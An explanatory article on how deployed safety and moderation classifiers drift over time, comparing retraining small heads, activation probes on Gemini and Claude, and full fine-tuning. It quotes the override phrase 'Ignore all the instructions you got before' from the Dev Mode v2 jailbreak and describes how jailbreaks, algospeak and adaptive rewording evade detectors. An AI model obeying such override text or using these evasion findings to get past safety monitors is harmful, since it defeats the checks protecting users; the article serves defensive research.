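# Model drift in deployed text classifiers and the cost of retraining small heads or whole transformers

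## What a text classifier is made of and how it drifts

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to a category, such as toxic or harmless. Social networks run classifiers on posts, chatbot companies run them on prompts and replies, and some journals and conferences now run them on submitted manuscripts. Common targets include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give help its safety training would normally block, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page, e-mail or file, hoping a model will read and obey them. Machine-text detection means deciding whether a large language model (LLM) produced a text, and most studies treat it as a yes-or-no question, according to *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025).

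Model drift is a text classifier's loss of accuracy after deployment. It can happen even when the classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same, because the texts change, the rules change, or someone replaces another model the classifier depends on. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes deployment as relying on a stationarity assumption, which is that future inputs will resemble the ones on which the developers calibrated the classifier. Attackers and ordinary changes in how people write can both break that assumption.

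### One prompt, step by step

Dev Mode v2 was the most popular jailbreak on the website JailbreakChat on 9 June 2023. It opens with "Ignore all the instructions you got before", orders the chatbot to play a version of itself with developer mode switched on, and ends with a slot for the user's question. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of how jailbreak detectors perform over time, calls the reusable part the exploit and the question the payload.

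Suppose a classifier receives this prompt before the chatbot does. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The encoder, a pretrained neural network (now usually a transformer), then turns all the tokens into a single list of numbers, the embedding z. This list is the same length for a one-line question as for a prompt of several pages. Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for its Gemini embedding models, gives a default length of 3,072 numbers.

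The last learned part is the head, a small classifier that turns the embedding into a score:

s = σ(w·z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The head multiplies each number in z by its weight in the list w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function σ maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. For example, if the sum for Dev Mode v2 is 2.2, the score is 0.90. If the operator has set the threshold τ to 0.8, the system flags the prompt.

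After a classifier flags a text, developers still have to decide what to do with it. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending the request to a human reviewer or intervening with the account, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

The embeddings where w·z + b = 0 form a flat boundary through the 3,072-dimensional space, with higher scores on one side and lower scores on the other. Changing the threshold shifts this boundary but can't turn it, which requires changing w. A threshold of 0.8, for example, puts the boundary where w·z + b is about 1.39.

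### What a team trains

In a frozen-encoder classifier, the team trains only w and b. It runs its labelled texts through a pretrained encoder, stores the embeddings and fits the head to them, often by logistic regression. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, built a toxicity classifier this way on embeddings from two Qwen language models. They chose logistic regression because, they say, limits on computing power favour simple classifiers in production. One linear classifier in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has only 5,377 parameters, one weight for each number in its input vector plus the constant b.

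Full fine-tuning starts from the same kind of pretrained encoder but adjusts every weight in both the encoder and the head. This changes the embedding to suit the task, so the encoder can learn to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts that the original version placed close together. It also means training millions or billions of weights. LoRA is a compromise that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

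A probe is a head that uses another model's activations instead of having its own encoder. A chatbot company already runs an LLM, the host model, on every prompt, and the host computes a vector of activations for each token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on activations from a middle layer of the host. The simplest classifier scores each token with a weighted sum of its activations and averages the scores over the prompt. If the average exceeds the threshold, the company can run a countermeasure instead of letting the host continue. The host has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe is the only added computation at run time.

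Probes and frozen-encoder heads both involve training a small network while leaving a large one unchanged, but they differ in who controls the large network. A team that runs a copy of an open encoder on its own servers decides when that encoder changes, whereas a probe's host model changes whenever the company ships a new chatbot, and the probe's maintainers may have no say in when that happens.

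### Kinds of drift

A classifier reads a text x, whose correct label y is 1 for a target text, such as a jailbreak, and 0 for a harmless one. Three quantities describe the texts and their labels: p(x) is how often each text appears, p(y) is the share of target texts in the traffic, and p(y|x) is the probability that label y is correct for text x.

Input drift is a change in p(x). In moderation, one example is algospeak, in which users alter their wording so that automated filters miss it but human readers still understand it. The meaning and the moderation rule stay the same, but the classifier receives strings that were rare or absent in its training data. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) defines a point past which further changes still help evade the detector, but most human readers no longer understand the text. Input drift can also occur without an adversary, such as when users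 start pasting long documents into a chatbot. Kramár and colleagues single out the shift from short to long inputs as a hard one for probes.

The share of target texts, p(y), can change while the texts stay much the same. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) estimated in *X under Musk's leadership* that the weekly volume of hate posts on X was about 50% higher after Elon Musk bought the platform than before, while overall activity rose by 8%, so the share of hate posts rose by nearly 40%. They identified hate posts with a word list and a toxicity classifier, so their count missed hate posts that used other words, and they say they cannot attribute the increase to any policy at X.

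Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the same text should now receive a different label. Meta rewrote its hate speech rules on 7 January 2025 (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). The new rules allow allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, so users may now call gay people mentally ill on Facebook, Threads and Instagram (Fortune, 2025). A classifier that had correctly learned the old rules became wrong about those posts overnight, even though their wording had not changed. X became stricter about the word "cisgender", which Hickey and colleagues say the platform now considers a slur.

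The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that data stream researchers commonly call any change concept drift, but it uses a stricter scheme in which covariate shift means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) does not. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses covariate shift for any change in p(x) and calls it "pure" when p(y|x) does not change. Piet and colleagues formally assume that p(x) and p(y) may change but p(y|x) may not, since a given prompt is either malicious or it isn't. A few lines later, they use "concept drift" to mean changes in user behaviour.

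In its table of shifts, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) marks p(y|x) as changing when the share of target texts changes, even if the contents of each class stay the same. This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a phrase is 20 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a request with that phrase is harmful about 2% of the time. If 10 in 1,000 are harmful, the figure is about 17%, although the labeling rule hasn't changed. This effect disappears for a text whose label is beyond doubt, so the assumption of Piet and colleagues is reasonable for jailbreaks. It is less reasonable for toxicity, where many comments are ambiguous. Here, concept drift means a change in the rule or in the meaning of the text, and a change in the share of target texts counts separately.

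### Two meanings of "upstream model"

People who maintain classifiers often blame a loss of accuracy on a change in an upstream model. The phrase covers two quite different events.

One kind of upstream model is a language model whose output the classifier has to judge or recognise. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 LLM versions rewrite the same 4,000 scientific abstracts, so that the science stayed constant and the wording varied with the version. A detector trained on earlier versions sometimes performed very poorly on text from a later one, even though the detector itself had not changed. A new generator therefore causes input drift, and in machine-text detection this drift affects only the machine-written class, because the human-written abstracts stay the same.

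In the second case, the upstream model is the encoder or host model that supplies the embeddings. When that model changes, the same text can produce a different vector. Google calls the embedding spaces of its two current models incompatible and tells customers who upgrade that they must re-embed all their existing data. Both models return 3,072 numbers by default, so a head trained on the older model's vectors will accept the newer model's vectors without an error and return an ordinary-looking score. That score means little, because the head learned each weight for what the old encoder put in that position.

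An old head can fail on a new encoder even when the embeddings have lost no information. Suppose the new encoder rotates the old embeddings by some rotation R, so that every z becomes Rz. The distances between texts stay the same, and a head with weights Rw would give exactly the old scores, because (Rw)·(Rz) = w·z. But the old head computes w·(Rz), which can be very different from w·z. Real updates need not be pure rotations. A new encoder may also separate the classes better or worse, in which case the information in the embeddings changes as well as their arrangement. Sahoo and colleagues included rotations among the disturbances they applied to embeddings, but these simulated model updates and were not observed in a real one.

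A new version of a chatbot changes both its replies and the activations that a probe reads while the chatbot writes them. Customers of a moderation service face something similar to the change in activations, because the provider may replace the whole classifier behind the same address. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model under its moderation service and that policies relying on particular scores may need recalibration.

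### Error rates and the flag count

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of target texts that a classifier catches, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts it flags. The two kinds of error affect different people. Nakajima and Mizuno report that one conference track rejected 178 submissions without review in 2026 after screening them with a commercial detector. A wrongly flagged author may have to contest a rejection, while reviewers who receive a text the detector missed read machine prose as if it were the author's own.

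Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR, so a TPR is hard to interpret without the matching FPR. Teams usually fix the FPR first. They score harmless texts held out of training, set the threshold so that only 1% score above it, and compare detectors by their TPR at that setting. Nakajima and Mizuno calibrate at 1% in this way, on human-written abstracts. The detectors in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) run at a stricter setting, a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues instead pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of both errors, with the heaviest weight on false flags. Either kind of calibration holds only for harmless texts like the ones in the sample, so the true FPR changes if harmless users change their habits.

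AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random target text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. It is convenient for checking whether a head still works at all. It is less useful to an operator because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks at 1% FPR.

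A change in p(y) alone does not change these measures, since each rate is calculated within one class of text. It does change the mix of true and false flags, which is lopsided at the low rates of harm typical of real traffic. Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier runs at 1% FPR and 98% TPR. It catches 980 harmful requests and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, for a total of 10,970 flags. If the TPR falls to 94.5%, matching the miss rate Piet and colleagues measured for a fixed jailbreak detector after nine months, the classifier catches 945 harmful requests. The false flags stay at 9,990, so the total is 10,935.

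Missed attacks have risen from 20 to 55, and flags have fallen by 35, or about 0.3%. No one watching a dashboard would notice that drop, because if requests are independent, chance alone moves the count of false flags by about 100 from one million requests to the next. A rise of less than 4% in harmful requests would also bring total flags back to 10,970.

Someone has to check flagged and unflagged texts against correct labels to see the loss in accuracy. Leong points out that these labels typically do not arrive in real time, so a periodic check may find the problem only after days or weeks. Statistical alarms on the classifier's scores may shorten the wait, but a change in scores does not prove that accuracy has fallen.

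Once a team knows or suspects that its detector has gotten worse, it has to decide what to update. Piet and colleagues argue against relying on the chatbot's own safety training, because retraining a frontier LLM is slow and expensive and its defences often lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. A team can update a separate classifier much more often. It can move the threshold in minutes, fit a new w and b to fresh labels, or retrain the encoder along with the head. Practitioners disagree about how much they need to change. Some keep the encoder frozen and replace the head often, since that takes little compute. Others doubt that a new head can recover a distinction the embedding never captured, so they fine-tune the whole transformer or use a larger prompted model instead. They also disagree about whether to retrain every week, at every model release, or only when there is evidence that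 performance has dropped.

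## The case for freezing the encoder and retraining a small head

The argument for freezing the encoder is that the encoder and the head go out of date at different speeds. A pretrained encoder has learned general features of language, such as whether a text gives orders, sets up a role to play or mentions a weapon, and these change slowly. The head's rule for which texts to flag can change overnight. If the embedding already contains the information the new rule needs, the team only has to fit new weights w and a new bias b and choose a new threshold.

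The case for retraining only the head is strongest for Meta's rewrite of its hate speech rules, because a frozen encoder would give the affected posts the same embeddings as before. The case is weaker for new jailbreaks, but many of them recombine familiar parts, such as a role for the chatbot and an order to ignore its instructions, and a new head can give those parts more weight. It is weakest for algospeak, because an encoder that wasn't trained on a coded spelling may give it an embedding far from that of the word it stands for, and the head may then have to learn the coded spellings one by one.

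Retraining the encoder only on new examples also tends to make the classifier less accurate on old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *When New Generators Arrive* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues that continued fine-tuning moves the embeddings of the old classes, so the boundaries that used to separate them become unstable. Freezing the encoder keeps those embeddings fixed, although a carelessly refitted head can still lose accuracy on the old classes.

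A team may have only a few hundred labelled examples of a new jailbreak within a week of spotting it. A linear head on 3,072-dimensional embeddings has 3,073 parameters to fit, while DeBERTa-v3-base, a transformer that many text classifiers start from, has 184 million. One frozen encoder can also serve separate heads for toxicity, jailbreaks and prompt injections, and the team can update one head without changing the others.

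### One update, step by step

Suppose a new jailbreak starts to circulate when a team already has 50,000 labelled prompts from earlier months. Reviewers then label 2,000 recent prompts, some of which use the jailbreak.

1. Encode: the team runs the 2,000 new prompts through the frozen encoder once and sets some of them aside for testing.
2. Store: it saves each embedding with its label, its date and the exact version of the encoder. At four bytes per number, all 52,000 embeddings take up about 640 MB.
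3. Refit: it fits a new w and b to the old and new training embeddings together. The old prompts don't have to go through the encoder again.
4. Reset the threshold: the new head's scores are on a different scale, so the old threshold of 0.8 no longer gives the same FPR. The team scores 10,000 recent harmless prompts that it kept out of training and picks the threshold that 100 of them exceed, for an FPR of 1%.
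5. Test: it compares the old and new heads on held-out examples of the new jailbreak, on older jailbreaks and on a separate sample of harmless prompts.
6. Deploy: the whole update is w, b and the threshold, or 3,074 numbers, which fit in about 12 KB.
7. Keep the old head: if something goes wrong, the team restores the previous 3,074 numbers.

Steps 4 and 5 are easy to get wrong. In step 4, chance moves the count of 100 by about 10, so the team knows its FPR to within roughly a tenth of its value. At a stricter setting of 0.1%, only 10 of the 10,000 prompts would exceed the threshold and the error would be about a third, so the team would need a much larger sample. In step 5, copies of one jailbreak often differ only in the question at the end. If copies appear in both the training and test sets, the new head will look better than it is.

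A frozen encoder makes step 6 safer. Because the old and new heads take the same embedding as input, the team can run both on live traffic for a week with only one extra weighted sum per prompt, and act only on the old head's decisions until it trusts the new one. Comparing two fully fine-tuned classifiers this way requires running two transformers.

### Updating a head from running sums

Logistic regression has no formula for its best weights, so the team above has to keep its old embeddings and search for the weights again at every update. Ridge regression has a formula. It sets y to 1 for target texts and −1 for harmless ones, and chooses the w that minimises

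Σ (w·z − y)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over all labelled texts, and the constant λ penalises large weights. (To include b, the team appends a 1 to every embedding.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

w = (A + λI)⁻¹c, where A = Σ z zᵀ and c = Σ z y

A is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th numbers of the embedding, summed over all texts. The list c holds the product of each embedding number and the label, summed the same way, and I is the identity matrix. The solution depends on the labelled texts only through A and c, so the team can add a new text's z zᵀ to A and its z y to c, solve again, and get exactly the same head as refitting on all the texts.

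A toy case with one-number embeddings shows this. Suppose there are two old texts, one with z = 2 and y = 1 and one with z = −1 and y = −1. Then A = 4 + 1 = 5 and c = 2 + 1 = 3, and with λ = 1 the weight is 3/6 = 0.5. Adding a harmless text with z = 1 and y = −1 changes A to 6 and c to 2, so the weight falls to 2/7, or about 0.29. Recomputing from all three texts gives the same sums and weight.

With 3,072-number embeddings, A has about 9.4 million entries and takes up 38 MB, whether it summarises five thousand texts or five million. *Mitigating Performance Discrepancy in Cross-Domain 3D Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), which uses the same sums to recognise 3D objects, also attributes memory use to the size of the matrices, not the number of training samples. A team that isn't allowed to keep its users' messages can delete them and still update the head. But the sums are valid only for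 the encoder that produced them, so a team that has deleted the texts can't rebuild the sums for a new encoder.

With ridge regression, every old text counts as much as it would in a full refit, but that doesn't guarantee the old accuracy. *SPARCL* (2026), a study of image classifiers on a frozen encoder, points out that all classes share one inverse matrix, so adding new examples can change the weights for an old class even if its label statistics stay fixed. The new head may therefore miss some old jailbreaks that the previous one caught, which is why step 5 includes them.

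Retaining every past example in the sums is a drawback when the rules change. After a change like Meta's, c still includes the old labels of posts that the new rules allow. A contains no labels, so it can stay as it is, but correcting c requires the embedding of every post whose label has changed. A team that kept only the two sums can't make that correction, though one that kept separate sums for each month or each category of rule can at least subtract the outdated part.

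### Adding new text generators to a frozen encoder

Sun and colleagues built a detector around these sums. It identifies which model wrote a text, a task called attribution, and must learn a new class whenever a new text generator appears. They first fine-tuned an encoder, either DeBERTa-v3-base or RoBERTa-base, on the initial classes and then froze it. This is a compromise between the two schools, since the whole encoder is trained once and only the head changes afterwards.

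Their method, RidgeFT, processes each embedding in two steps before the ridge regression. First, it shrinks the directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, because these tend to reflect topic or length rather than the generator. It then multiplies the result by a fixed random matrix, sets negative values to zero and rescales. The resulting 4,096 numbers let a linear head draw boundaries that are curved in the original space. For each class, RidgeFT stores the number of texts, the sum of their processed embeddings, and a matrix like A.

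The main experiments used human writing and the output of five LLMs, with up to 15,000 texts per class, from academic writing and social media. Sun and colleagues trained RidgeFT on five of the six classes, then added the last LLM. They report an average F1 of 0.886 over all six classes, 0.902 on the old ones and 0.804 on the new one. F1 combines the share of a class's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are right, and a perfect score is 1. RidgeFT beat the best competing results by 0.037 overall and 0.107 on the new class. The competing methods also learned classes one at a time, with at most 100 stored texts per old class, so these margins don't show how RidgeFT compares with a full retrain on all the data. A RidgeFT update took a few seconds, while a full retrain took about 50 minutes.

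The design of the head mattered a great deal. In one setting, with GPT-4o-mini as the new generator, a head that assigned each text to the nearest class average scored 0.495 on the new class. Ridge regression on the same frozen embeddings scored 0.844, and the full method scored 0.881. The embeddings contained information about GPT-4o-mini even though the encoder had never trained on its output, but the simplest head failed to use it.

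Class weights were just as important when labels were scarce. With 20% of the new generator's texts, RidgeFT scored 0.760 on the new class when every text had equal weight and 0.878 when every class had equal total weight. A team adding a few hundred examples of a new jailbreak to 50,000 old prompts faces the same kind of imbalance, and may need to weight the new examples more heavily for retraining to change the head noticeably.

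The frozen encoder did perform worse over a longer test. Sun and colleagues trained it on text from humans and three LLMs released between February and July 2023, froze it, and then added text from four later LLMs in order of release, the last from July 2024. Average F1 fell from 0.956 to 0.795, and the last LLM added scored 0.702. Part of that fall would happen with any encoder, because telling eight sources apart is harder than telling four apart. Sun and colleagues suggest refreshing the encoder periodically and updating only the head many times in between.

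### Prompt-injection detectors on general-purpose embeddings

A stricter version of the frozen approach uses a general-purpose encoder without the initial fine-tuning. Ayub and Majumdar (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*. They collected 467,057 prompts from public datasets, 23.5% of them malicious, and embedded them with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and two open models. They then trained logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees (XGBoost and random forests).

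Logistic regression did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.637 on the OpenAI embeddings and less on the others. A random forest reached 0.764 on the same OpenAI embeddings. Changing only the head produced a large gain, but the detector was still weak. The gap between the two heads suggests that a good embedding doesn't always make a linear classifier sufficient.

The random forest nevertheless beat three public detectors that other developers had fine-tuned from DeBERTa. Those detectors had AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.531 on the same test prompts, which is close to guessing. The comparison favoured the forest, because Ayub and Majumdar drew its training and test prompts at random from the same pool, while the other detectors were trained on different data. The result is better evidence for training on recent examples of one's own traffic than for freezing the encoder. The paper's precision and recall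 figures don't resolve this, because one DeBERTa detector has a reported recall of 0.988 and precision of 0.762 with an AUROC of 0.500, which is impossible if malicious prompts are the positive class.

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trains a larger head on a frozen general-purpose encoder. Its name refers to an AI agent drifting from its user's task towards an attacker's, not to model drift. An agent here is an LLM that carries out a task by calling tools such as e-mail or a browser, and DriftNet detects from the agent's log whether an injected instruction took control. The frozen encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns each step of the log into 768 numbers. Four more numbers record details such as whether the agent sent something to an address outside the user's contacts. The head, a small transformer with 1.8 million weights, then processes the whole sequence.

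Because the encoder never changes, Pinjari and Saint-Germain computed the embeddings once and reused them for every training run. This let them train 20 versions with different settings, and each pass over the data took minutes on one GPU. The chosen version reached an F1 of 0.983 on 1,722 test logs that shared no task templates with the training logs. It flagged none of the 218 logs in which the agent saw an injection and resisted it. A logistic regression on six hand-made features, trained on the same training logs, reached an F1 of 0.678.

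These numbers probably overstate the detector's performance. A single model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote all the logs, and a simple lookup of the user and contacts in a log separates compromised logs from safe ones with 86% accuracy. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that the text embeddings could pick up this shortcut. They also didn't compare DriftNet with a fine-tuned encoder, so the experiment doesn't show how much freezing the encoder reduced performance.

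### Google's probes for Gemini

The strongest evidence for small heads comes from companies that run them as probes on their own chatbots. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported that linear probes on a chatbot's model detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. Retraining only the model's final layer for the task outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

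Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well such probes work when the inputs change. Their probes are meant to detect cyber misuse, which here means asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with attacking computer systems. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble the everyday work of security staff, and even ordinary programming questions. The researchers trained the main probes only on short prompts and conversations, and added prompts that contained whole code repositories to the test. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

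The simplest probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts because a harmful request of 200 tokens makes up only 1/4,500 of the average in a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%. Its weights have to add up to one over the whole prompt, so the many ordinary tokens can together outweigh the few that matter.

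Kramár and colleagues fixed this by changing how the probe pools its token scores. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring units and takes the highest token score from each, so long prompts no longer dilute the signal. It missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, since any one of a million tokens could produce a stray high score. The probe they selected for further tests computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd token has less influence but a short harmful passage still stands out.

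| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Ten-token window probe (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
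| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

Retraining the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A probe needs the activations of every token rather than one embedding per text, so the cached data grow with prompt length. If each token had 4,096 activations at two bytes each, one 900,000-token prompt would fill about 7 GB. Neither repair changed Gemini's weights. Gemini's activations already contained enough information to catch most long attacks, but the original probes lost it by averaging the activations.

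The last three rows of the table show results for LLMs instructed to judge each prompt. The selected probe did better than Flash Lite and somewhat worse than Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. One variant of the window probe had an error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash, although Kramár and colleagues write that this variant outperforms all the LLMs. The error bars are wide, so it is fair to call the best probes comparable to the LLMs, but not better.

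The weighted error counts a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes sense for a product where attacks are very rare. A probe can therefore have a weighted error under 3% and still miss a quarter of the attacks that unfold over several turns, about twice as many as Flash.

Kramár and colleagues combined the two kinds of detector in a cascade. The probe classifies a prompt on its own when its score is very low or very high, and passes everything between two thresholds to the LLM. Deferring about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide here too. Sending still more cases to the LLM eventually raised the error again, so the probe must have classified some prompts correctly that the LLM got wrong.

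Refitting a small non-linear probe can produce quite different weights depending on the random starting point, so Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Choosing the best run instead of the median one typically reduced test error by only 0.3 percentage points, while moving from the linear probe to the best design reduced it by 3.9. A team with limited time should probably work on the pooling before training extra runs.

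Google has since put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and they cite recent arguments that full robustness to such attacks may be impossible. On harmful requests that another model had reworded to get past detectors, the selected probe missed 42% and prompted Flash missed 21%. A team that refits its head every week can respond to attacks it has seen, but these results give no reason to think the new head will stop the next adaptive attacker.

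### Anthropic's probes and Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers detect jailbreaks of its Claude chatbots and are trained on synthetic examples that follow a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 2026) adds linear probes to this system. Each probe reads both the user's prompt and Claude's reply and produces a score at every token, so the system can stop a harmful reply partway through. At each token, the probe takes as input the activations from all of the host model's layers, joined into one long vector.

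Scoring every token creates a problem with labels, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would raise the probe's scores for those openings too. Anthropic's researchers weighted each token's training error by the exponential of its current score, averaged over 16 tokens. A token with an averaged score of 3 before the sigmoid counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −2, so low scores in a harmless opening add almost nothing to the training error. The averaging also keeps a single odd token from getting a whole reply flagged. In the researchers' tests, weighting and averaging together worked better than either alone.

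The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a host model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations, *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the total as 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 floating-point operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

To see what is lost by training only a probe, the researchers compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned transformers, one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of that size. They set all three to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and ran them on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose work was not in the training data. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, which was better than the smaller transformer and almost as good as the larger one. It flagged more harmless scientific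 questions than the transformers, even though all three had the same false-positive rate on general chat.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave better results than using either alone or pairing the two fine-tuned classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two fine-tuned classifiers' scores were with each other. This suggests the host model's activations carry some information that a separate model reading the text misses.

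The production system is a cascade built on this finding. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 watches every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is 55% probe and 45% classifier. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. According to Anthropic's announcement, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to compute costs, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

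To look for missed attacks, Anthropic also paid people to try to break the system. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. A cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers without a probe had five in 569,000 attempts, and a single large classifier had two in 226,000. With counts this small, the difference in rates could easily be chance. The results support the claim that adding a probe let the defence run with much less computation and no obvious loss of robustness, but they don't show that a probe is enough without a fine-tuned transformer. The labels used to train the Sonnet 4 probe also came from a fine-tuned classifier, based on Sonnet 4 itself, although Anthropic found that labels from its synthetic data worked about as well.

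## The case for larger detectors, fine-tuned or prompted

A head can only use what the encoder has put into the embedding. If two texts get the same embedding, any head will give them the same score, no matter how often the team retrains it. Larger detectors can help when a new attack depends on something the encoder's training did not require it to represent, such as a coded spelling or the relation between two distant parts of a prompt. The team can train the encoder along with the head, so that the features change to suit the threat, or use a language model general enough to recognise the threat from a written description, without any retraining.

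Google and Anthropic got good results from probes, but those probes used the activations of large chatbots. A small, frozen embedding model may capture less of the information a classifier needs, as Ayub and Majumdar's weak results with OpenAI's embeddings suggest.

### What full fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning starts with a pretrained encoder, a new head and a set of labelled texts. Training repeats four steps:

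1. Score: the model computes s for a small batch of texts, often 16 or 32.
2. Measure the error: the usual loss for one text is L = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]. A jailbreak (y = 1) with a score of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and one with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11.
3. Trace the error back: the derivative of L with respect to the head's sum w·z + b is s − y, or −0.8 for the jailbreak that scored 0.2. Multiplying it by z gives the gradient for the head's weights, and frozen-encoder training stops there. Full fine-tuning also multiplies s − y by w, which gives the gradient for the embedding itself. It then applies the chain rule layer by layer to find how much each weight in the encoder contributed.
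4. Update: every weight θ changes to θ − η·∂L/∂θ, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained prompt-injection detectors on 20,000 texts for up to three epochs, or full passes through the training texts. They set aside about 1,000 of the texts and stopped early if performance on those levelled off. With batches of 32, the other 19,000 texts would make about 600 updates per epoch. The starting learning rates were small, at 0.00005 for Google's FLAN-T5 models and 0.000005 for DeBERTa. Large steps would destroy the useful features already in the pretrained weights.

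A toy example shows what a linear head on fixed features can't do. Suppose an application handles either e-mail or code, and the documents it processes may contain instructions about either. Instructions on the application's own subject are harmless, and instructions on the other subject are injections. The frozen embedding has two numbers. The first, z₁, is 1 if the application handles e-mail and −1 if it handles code, and z₂ describes the instruction in the same way. A linear head has to put both mismatches above the boundary and both matches below it:

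w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0

w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b < 0

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives b > 0, and adding the second pair gives b < 0, so no linear head works. Fine-tuning can change the encoder so that it outputs the product z₁z₂, which is 1 for matches and −1 for mismatches, and a linear head can classify from that number alone.

A non-linear head could compute the product too, so the example supports improving the head as much as improving the encoder. But if the encoder gave e-mail instructions and code instructions the same z₂, no head could distinguish a match from a mismatch, and only changing the encoder would help.

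### Forgetting, and mixing old examples back in

An encoder uses the same weights to embed old and new texts. If a team fine-tunes it only on this month's jailbreaks, the loss doesn't include errors on last year's, so an update can ruin the scores on those older jailbreaks without raising the loss. The team may not notice this catastrophic forgetting if its test set is also recent.

The standard remedy is replay, or mixing old examples back into the training data. The team minimises L_new + α·L_old, where α sets how much the old examples count. The proportions need care. Suppose a team has 50,000 old prompts and 2,000 new ones. If it shuffles them together, a batch of 32 contains about one new prompt, and the old prompts dominate every update. If it fills half of each batch with new prompts, it goes through them 25 times for each pass through the old ones, and the model may memorise the new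 prompts. One compromise is to use a few thousand old prompts per epoch, chosen to cover every earlier kind of jailbreak.

Replay takes more compute when a team fine-tunes the whole transformer than when it retrains only a head. The encoder changes at every update, so stored embeddings go out of date and each old text has to pass through the whole network again. The team also has to keep the texts themselves, which its privacy rules may forbid.

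### LoRA as a middle course

A transformer layer multiplies its input x by several weight matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves such a matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so Wx becomes Wx + BAx.

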